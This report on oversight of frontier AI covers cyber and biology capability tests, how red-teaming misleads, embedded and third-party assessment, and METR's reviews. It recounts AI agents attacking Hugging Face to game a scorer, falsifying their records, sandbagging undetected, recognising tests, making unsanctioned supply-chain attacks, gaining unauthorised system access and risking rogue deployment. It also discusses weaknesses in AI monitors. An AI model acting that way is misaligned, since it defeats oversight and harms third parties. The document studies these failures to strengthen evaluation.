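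The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network ran automated protection, but no security team was watching it or responding to alarms. One set of Windows defences was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a small network is easier to navigate but offers fewer ways in. The lack of internet access, however, probably made the task harder.

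AISI also misconfigured the network's router, which let the models pose as machines already inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The test is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but it could overstate their chance of completing a whole attack from outside. The error shouldn't affect the comparison between models much, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside it.

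AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. The Astra models did much of this. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. The test may not be conclusive, because the network had no defenders and lacked some protections, so it was arguably not fully hardened. However, Thesis9 reports that AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget, better software around the model or a human partner could all improve them.

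None of this measures how well OpenAI's safeguards work, which would require a separate test. A customer who asked the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra to do the same thing would face refusals and monitoring.

### A trial with 153 novices

Many thresholds for biological weapons concern what a person can do with a model's help rather than what the model can do alone. The most direct way to measure this is a human uplift trial, which compares people working with and without a model. Researchers assign people to the two groups at random because those who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated.

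*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The graders did not know which group had produced the work.

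The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial was also a weak test because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

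There were signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group reached the stage. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial to test than as a finding.

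Raman and colleagues proposed a limit of a 25-percentage-point gain at any relevant stage of an attack. For all three core tasks together, a standard calculation puts the gain from AI between −10 and 7 points, well below that limit. For growing cells, the range is about −2 to 28 points, which includes the limit. Under Raman and colleagues' rule, that calls for a larger trial, even though the trial's main result showed no effect.

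The trial doesn't show that current models are safe. For most of it, participants used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the end. Those models often gave people incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A newer model that made fewer of these mistakes could help a novice much more. Participants also had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

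Newer models' higher test scores also don't show that these models would help. The 2025 models already outperformed experts on some written biology tests, yet they made little difference in the laboratory. Astra's score on troubleshooting virology experiments is a reason to repeat the trial with current models, but it can't replace a new trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their trial also covered only novices, so it has little bearing on thresholds for helping experts or well-funded teams.

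The trial may overstate the danger in one respect. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and simplified some of the tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the work but had no authority over the design, and blind grading limited how much any sponsor could influence the results.

### How red-teaming can mislead

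If testers put too little effort into elicitation, a dangerous model can look harmless. The clearest sign of too little effort is that scores are still rising when the budget runs out. Another is that a second team gets much better results from the same model. AISI found that raising the limits on computing power changed how fast the field seemed to be advancing. It also acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have beaten Zero Energy with more time, a larger budget or different instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is good evidence that the Astra models are stronger, but weaker evidence that it can't do the task at all.

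A model may also behave differently because it has worked out that it is being tested, and hiding a test from a capable agent is evidently difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent in an isolated environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

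Testers can check whether the model mentions being tested in its reasoning, and whether its scores change when the same task is made to look less like an exam. A model that fails easy tasks but passes harder ones is also suspicious. Testers can also train the model briefly on the task, since a sudden large improvement suggests that it already had the skill. None of these checks is conclusive. OpenAI's testers found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without being caught, so finding no warning signs is only modestly reassuring.

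Narrow coverage is harder to notice, because every individual result may be correct. In OpenAI's tests, Astra never tried to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so more than half the time. In September 2026, however, AISI found that in its simulations Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the targets were people who maintain open-source software. The results are compatible because the testers put the model in different situations, but someone who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have thought Astra far better behaved than its predecessors. A red team's report should therefore list the scenarios the team didn't test.

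A test becomes saturated when models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks about exploiting software flaws, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The original test was too easy to measure the limit of the model's ability.

Testers can guard against saturation by including tasks that no model can yet do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 20 of 22 problems in the firm's simplest set, which leaves little room to measure a better model. In a harder set, it solved none of the problems in the top category, "Elite". The difficulty labels in that set need some caution, though, because problems that are hard for people aren't always hard for a model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy problems, 15% of the medium ones and 17%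 of the hard ones. By contrast, the Astra models beat Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, so the test in its present form can distinguish between them only by speed and cost.

Good findings are also wasted if decision-makers never receive them or receive them in a misleading form. Some news coverage of Zero Energy suggested that a model had done in five hours what took people five months, but the five months were how long AISI took to build the network, not how long a human attacker would need to break into it. Executives who see only a one-line summary can make a similar mistake, so the summary should include the threshold, model version, state of the safeguards and uncertainty along with the result.

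Before testing starts, the developer should name who will receive the findings, agree what result would delay a release, and allow enough time to act on the findings. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI tested that model from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November, four days after the tests ended. The company says it launched the model with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, but AISI ran its tests with the safeguards off, so its results can't show whether the tighter ones are strong enough.

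## Choosing outside assessors and agreeing their access

A developer and an assessor have to settle what they want to find out before they can agree on what the assessor should see. AISI needed only a working copy of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, to learn that the model could take over a simulated company network. That test couldn't show whether OpenAI would notice one of its AI agents trying the same thing inside OpenAI, because that depends on monitoring software, permissions and staff that outsiders don't normally see.

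### What each kind of assessment can establish

Most outside evaluators have tested frontier models by sending requests over the internet to the developer's servers. These tests can measure what a model can do and how easily its safeguards fail. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says outside assessments can confirm a developer's own results and supplement its expertise.

Evaluators usually get the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that a company may use a model internally long before selling it. During that time, the danger depends as much on the company's controls as on the model.

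An outsider can also review a developer's risk report, its own account of the dangers and safeguards. The reviewer judges whether the evidence supports the conclusions and may find a weak argument or a missing test. But a reviewer who sees only the report has to trust the facts in it. If the developer wrongly believes that it monitors all its AI agents, the reviewer will probably believe it too.

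An audit compares a company's practices with a written standard, which can be a law or the company's own policy. One practical advantage, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), a US digital rights non-profit, is that a defined standard can turn a finding into a required repair or a barrier to selling the product. However, a company can pass an audit by following a weak standard. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

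In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first one at a frontier developer. In March 2026, one person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. METR found a flaw it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator working through an interface would have had little chance of finding it.

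Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of internal risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also promised employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support, which commits them to much less.

A government institute can carry out any of these assessments. It doesn't depend on developers' fees, and it can draw on secret intelligence about likely attackers. But unless the law lets it demand access, it needs the developer's cooperation to see an unreleased model or an internal system.

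The forum post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* points out that all of this can be called "third-party risk assessment". A company's announcement that outsiders assessed its model therefore means little until the company says what they examined.

### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can give. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions.

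Level 1 roughly matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI in general. They want the most advanced developers to soon reach level 2, which requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, the auditor would have enough evidence to rule out any significant deception by the company.

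Suppose a developer says that it monitors every AI agent its staff use. A level 1 auditor might test the monitor and read the company's description of what it covers. A level 2 auditor might also inspect the logs and interview the engineers. For level 4, the auditor would have to show that the company had no hidden group of agents and had not altered the logs. Proving that something doesn't exist is much harder than testing what the company hands over. For now, even a good audit is better at catching honest mistakes than deliberate deception.

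The evidence also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make a correct finding misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, so that the finding lapses automatically when an assumption stops being true. For example, a finding that a monitor covers every agent would lapse when the company introduced a new kind of agent.

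The case for more auditing comes largely from people who would carry out the audits or who already promote auditing. Miles Brundage runs an institute devoted to AI verification, and several of his co-authors work for evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* has eight authors, four of whom also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

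### Seven questions to settle in advance

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and an embedded assessor should answer before they start. Most also apply to other kinds of assessment.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on those agents, model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How to gather information | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of comparable senior staff |
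| How long to stay | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
| When to assess | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after set events, unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms to set | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree all four beforehand |
| What to publish | Nothing, a statement that the review happened, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
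| Where serious findings go | No set route, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body |

The three areas in the first row all concern a developer's own use of AI. To check the limits on agents, evaluators could tell a capable model to break out of its isolated environment and see how long the company takes to notice. To check alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended), they could test copies saved at different points in training, which can show changes that they would miss by testing only the finished model. For example, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of its training.

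Evaluators need access to systems, staff and documents because each can expose errors in the others. For example, a policy may require someone to review every alarm, but an engineer may admit that nobody does so at weekends, and a test alarm would show whether the engineer is right. Charnock and colleagues want developers to grant requests for further information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and to tell the evaluator that reason. Even with full access, evaluators may miss things, because staff may censor themselves or move a discussion to a channel that the evaluators can't read.

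A fixed period is easier to plan but may be too short. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They needed six, and OpenAI had to agree to the extra visits. Even then, they could not question the model involved. An annual three-week visit would cover only about 6% of the year, while internal systems change all the time. The US nuclear regulator deals with a similar problem by stationing at least two resident inspectors at each plant.

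During continuous assessment, evaluators may grow friendly with the people they assess. Charnock and colleagues suggest having the evaluators' off-site colleagues periodically review the findings. Where continuous assessment isn't yet possible, they would accept regular visits of flexible length, with more visits after major changes. Letting developers choose the timing is weaker, because they may invite assessors when they expect good results.

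OpenAI's latest arrangement is longer than a visit but not permanent. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published in November, announced that six people would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. If all six work full time, the project will involve about 35 times as much staff time as METR's pilot at Anthropic.

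Publication terms deserve the closest reading. Charnock and colleagues propose letting a developer correct factual errors and remove sensitive information, but not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected the conclusions. The terms of the OpenAI investigation gave the developer much more control. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, except an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. By contrast, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for a wider report on frontier risks and let it publish without their approval.

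An exit clause would let the developer block publication of the findings altogether, although the public would still learn that the assessment had taken place. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also hide the findings that outsiders most need to see. Charnock and colleagues ultimately want guarantees that developers can't block publication. At OpenAI, Apollo obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which is useful because it lets an evaluator at least tell readers what it could not examine.

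Serious findings would go first to someone like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who would be accountable for the company's response. That person may lack the authority to impose a costly fix or may want to play the problem down, so the assessor also needs a route to the board. Charnock and colleagues would eventually add a route to government for exceptional cases, but they think companies may resist this while assessments are voluntary. They don't specify what makes a finding serious enough to escalate. A developer and an assessor should write that down before either sees a result, for the same reason a developer should set its risk limit before testing.

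### Trade secrets, legal risk and cost

Evaluators who work in a developer's offices may see valuable code or overhear research plans. Charnock and colleagues argue that other industries already manage this risk. In patent cases, for example, experts inspect source code on secured computers at a law firm and can't take copies away. An AI developer could provide the laptops, log what evaluators do on them and screen any material they take out. On-site work can be safer than remote testing, which may require the developer to send log-in credentials over the internet, where an attacker could steal them.

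Evaluators could also agree not to join a competitor for a set period. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job with a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators might pose less risk to trade secrets than employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival. That is plausible, but security rules can also weaken an assessment. For instance, a developer that controls the evaluators' notes can make it hard for them to prove what they saw.

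Legal risk is harder to remove. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a report on an AI developer could end up in court in the same way. The contract can require evaluators to warn the developer about legal demands and to ask the court for confidentiality. Beyond that, Charnock and colleagues say, developers will largely have to accept the risk, because an assessment that can't uncover anything embarrassing gives no assurance. They concede that a voluntary system exposes only the companies that take part, which is a fair argument for requiring every frontier developer to do so.

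Evaluators need legal protection too. A "safe harbour" clause is a developer's promise not to sue them for good-faith work within the agreed scope. Without one, an evaluator might avoid the most revealing tests or soften its conclusions.

To limit costs, Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a staff member who coordinates the visit. They note that much of the work, such as vetting people and setting up laptops, resembles hiring an employee. They expect the value of finding serious flaws to substantially outweigh the cost, though they base this on judgement rather than calculation. OpenAI's experience gives their view some support, since the company said the Hugging Face incident brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

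The shortage of qualified evaluators may matter more than money, because developers can afford to host a few more people but nobody can train experienced evaluators quickly. Putting a team the size of Apollo's at each of five developers would take 30 people, who would then have less time to test models before release.

### Minimum conditions and the problem of payment

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of evaluation organisations that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs. Its open letter of 18 September 2026, which more than 100 people signed, sets five minimum conditions for embedded assessment. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for the following:

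- Evaluators keep editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Developers don't own or govern them, give them other significant business, or make any reward depend on the findings.
- Developers bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the board. Developers get limited time to request redactions, and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
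- Developers don't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data that belongs to customers and other outsiders.

These conditions would rule out an exit clause and the broad redaction rights that OpenAI had in the Hugging Face investigation. They allow a developer to pay its assessor, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But an assessor may still be lenient with a client in the hope of further work, even if nobody mentions that work.

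The forum also published a more detailed standard, AEF-1, in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Some evaluators already use it. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has its own rules that expand on the standard.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman considers AEF-1 far too weak. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines a company offering a job to an evaluator who is still assessing it, with shares and four times the evaluator's current salary. By Bak-Coleman's reading, the standard's employment check misses pending job offers, recent jobs and past consulting. The standard also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

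That last objection weakens the case for funding from charitable foundations, the usual alternative to payment by developers. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that billionaires, their foundations and a steady exchange of staff tie many of the forum's twelve members to the AI industry. For example, the head of Guidelight used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

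The criticism is stronger for current interests, such as a pending job offer or a donor's shares, than for past jobs, because current interests give someone a reason to want a particular result now. Few people understand frontier AI systems without having worked with their developers, and Charnock and colleagues think banning everyone with earlier connections would be impractical. They prefer disclosure, waiting periods and rotation of evaluators. Disclosure takes little effort, so there is little excuse for omitting donors' stakes.

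Other proposals would put an intermediary between the developer and the assessor. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests a pooled fund, so that small assessors don't depend directly on the companies whose products they evaluate. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposes a body to handle accreditation and funding. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Even with a pooled fund, lenient assessors would still get more work if each developer could choose its own assessor from an approved list.

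### Anthropic's rules for external review

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 gives unusually specific rules for outside review of the company's risk reports. Anthropic calls this review an experiment and notes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

A review is compulsory only if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. A redaction is significant if readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the company's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets this description. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review of any risk report.

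Anthropic selects the reviewers, consults the board and must get the trust's approval. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous abilities, including how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company.

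Reviewers receive the risk report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. Anthropic may withhold material from them only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, so sensitivity alone is not enough reason. It can divide the report among several reviewers, as long as each section goes to at least one of them. It then asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

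About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review audits the company against a standard it wrote itself and doesn't cover whether the resulting decisions were safe.

### Whether the company keeps control

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The main reason for doubt is that a company that chooses and pays its assessor can influence the result without editing the report.

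A company that chooses its own reviewer can bias the outcome even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose five qualified reviewers each have a 60% chance of objecting to a risk report, and they judge independently. A reviewer picked at random would object 60% of the time. If the company could learn all five reviewers' views first and pick the most favourable reviewer, it would face an objection only when all five objected, or about 8% of the time (0.6⁵).

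The trust's veto makes this kind of selection harder but doesn't rule it out, because Anthropic still proposes the candidates. The trust is also part of Anthropic's own governance. A stronger rule would let the trust, or a body outside the company, propose the candidates and choose among them.

The rules on money don't specify who pays the reviewer. Anthropic says reviewers should not be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on working with Anthropic and similar companies. Read literally, that allows a firm that earns 90% of its income from AI developers. The ban on financial interests also doesn't mention a donor's shares or a pending job offer, so Bak-Coleman's imaginary evaluator might qualify.

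Anthropic also has considerable control over whether a compulsory review happens, because it judges whether a model has passed the automated research threshold. A model that passed only the higher biological threshold would not trigger a review, however much Anthropic redacted. If Anthropic publishes a report with few redactions, nobody has a duty to check its reasoning, although the company can reasonably say that anyone is free to do so. The trust's power to request a review is the best protection in these cases, provided the trust uses it.

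Anthropic's executives approve a risk report before it goes to the board, and the formal review begins only after that approval, which further limits a reviewer's influence. Anthropic usually seeks informal comments from outsiders earlier, and it hopes eventually to complete the full review before the board and the trust consider the report. The rules do not require it to answer the reviewers or follow their recommendations. Charnock and colleagues would require a public response to each recommendation, with a plan and reasons for any refusal.

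The rules on access and publication are much better. Anthropic gives outside reviewers a nearly complete report and lets them publicly criticise its redactions and its conduct, which a company that wanted a review only for show would not do. It also gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading. But the reviewers see only the report, not the systems it describes, so they can find bad reasoning more easily than false or missing facts. The embedded team that Amodei has promised could check those facts if its contract matches his description.

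Even an assessor with complete freedom can't make a company act on the findings. Miranda Bogen, who used to lead responsible-AI work at Meta, thinks outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

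Future access may be harder to deal with than payment. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage, since an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back. Some organisations are less exposed. In the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood said that losing its official relationships with developers would not threaten its existence. But if Redwood were shut out, it would no longer see a developer's internal systems, and neither would the public. Independent funding can't solve that problem, which would take a contract that the developer can't easily end or a law that obliges it to let assessors in.

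## What outside assessments have found and what changed as a result

METR did most of the published 2026 assessments that relied on a developer's internal records. Its *Updates* list several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and tests of finished models and of monitoring systems. The table covers these reviews and two wider investigations, one of which METR did with Redwood Research.

| Published | Subject | What the assessors had | Conclusion |
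|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The report and some non-public evidence | Risk very low, but several supporting claims weak |
| May | Anthropic's February report, section on automated research | The report and further non-public material | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it |
| May | AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Non-public information from all four | Agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment |
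| August | The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | Six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 transcripts | About 700 agents took part |
| October | Anthropic's August report, section on misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Risk low, but the case for ruling out misalignment far from adequate |
| November | Anthropic's August report, section on automated research | A private version and extensive internal data | Risk low, but an early-warning threshold plausibly crossed |

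### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR (2026) agreed in March that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of sabotage, partly because people had already used the model for weeks without serious trouble.

The May review was harsher. Anthropic had argued, partly on the basis of a survey of how its staff used the model, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the original evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report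 after the review.

In both cases, METR reached the same conclusion as Anthropic by relying partly on weeks of uneventful use after release. A developer deciding whether to release its next model won't have that evidence for it.

The October review concerned the risk that Anthropic's models might pursue goals their developer didn't intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from very low to low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with eight claims. The main ones are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm covertly, that their known misbehaviour is unlikely to do much damage, that severe hidden misalignment across most situations is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably block many of the remaining routes to catastrophe.

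Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, accepted the low risk rating as their best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

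Those judgements are compatible. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being seriously misaligned, and that a misaligned model would pass the alignment tests 60% of the time, perhaps by recognising them. If an aligned model always passes, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment only to about 6%. If a misaligned model has a 1% chance of being capable of a catastrophe, and safeguards would stop half of such catastrophes, the overall risk is about 0.03%, which is low even though the tests are poor.

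If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, and nothing else changes, the risk rises to about 1.6%. With a test that a misaligned model passes only 1% of the time, the risk would stay near 0.03% even for the more capable model. So METR's agreement about the models of July 2026 offers little reassurance about later ones unless Anthropic's tests or safeguards have improved too. Anthropic acknowledges much of this problem in its list of limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger.

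The reviewers also read unpublished material. Some examples left out of the public report made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's written account. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback, and none altered a conclusion.

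On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff were getting the employee-like access that Amodei had promised. This was five days before METR published its criticism, so it wasn't a response to the published review. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic has no veto over METR's publication of its risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

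The November assessors had much better access. METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and used what it learned to review the August report's section on that subject. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. This disagreement is more useful than a complaint about a survey, because a warning threshold is meant to prompt preparation before the danger arrives.

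However, readers can't check METR's reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. This concern is plausible because a detailed account of how AI accelerates research would interest any competitor. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it.

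The October review was less thorough than the November assessment, but its text was complete. The public can verify less of the November assessment. Giving assessors better access won't by itself let everyone else judge a developer's safety.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must attack a program through one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be attacked in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

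*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents wanted clues about how an automated scorer would judge their work, so they could trick it into passing them. Their reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

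At least 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. The cases the investigators found were small experiments, and the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the scorer rather than people. The investigators could not rule out having missed subtler changes. This matters beyond one incident because assessors usually treat a transcript as a reliable record of an agent's actions.

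OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it publicly the next day. In its technical report, OpenAI says that the models were running without the safeguards it applies to its products, and that the incident did not affect customer data.

The investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, mostly about what the agents did and why. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach or the company's planned repairs. They also did not study how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May and the breach of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The report is therefore a poor basis for judging OpenAI's conduct, though it describes the agents' behaviour in detail.

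The evidence was also limited. The investigators could not question the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. They could request data but not collect it from OpenAI's systems themselves. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts OpenAI found by searching for signs of intrusion. They did not get a broader set of 1,196, which overlapped with the first, until the third visit. They then estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board during the attack period. They substantially expanded and revised the report after each return visit, so the original two-day plan would have produced a much weaker account.

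Nobody could read that much material in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it lied to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

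Particular repairs are hard to attribute to the investigation, because OpenAI had paused some training and tightened its security before the investigators published on 26 August, and their scope did not include its remediation. OpenAI's own account did draw partly on their work. They also gave the public a much fuller description of the agents' cooperation, including where the evidence might be wrong.

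### Other problems that came to light

METR had warned of related dangers before the July attack. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents at four developers might start a rogue deployment, operating without the company's permission or oversight. According to an automated summary by URIBurner (2026), the main finding was that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment but couldn't make it very robust. The attack made the general concern much harder to dismiss, although it was a different scenario.

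In March, METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and found weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had fixed by the time METR reported on the test (METR, 2026). In October, METR reported that it and Redwood had also found several new weaknesses in a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Preparing for an outside review can also expose a problem. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

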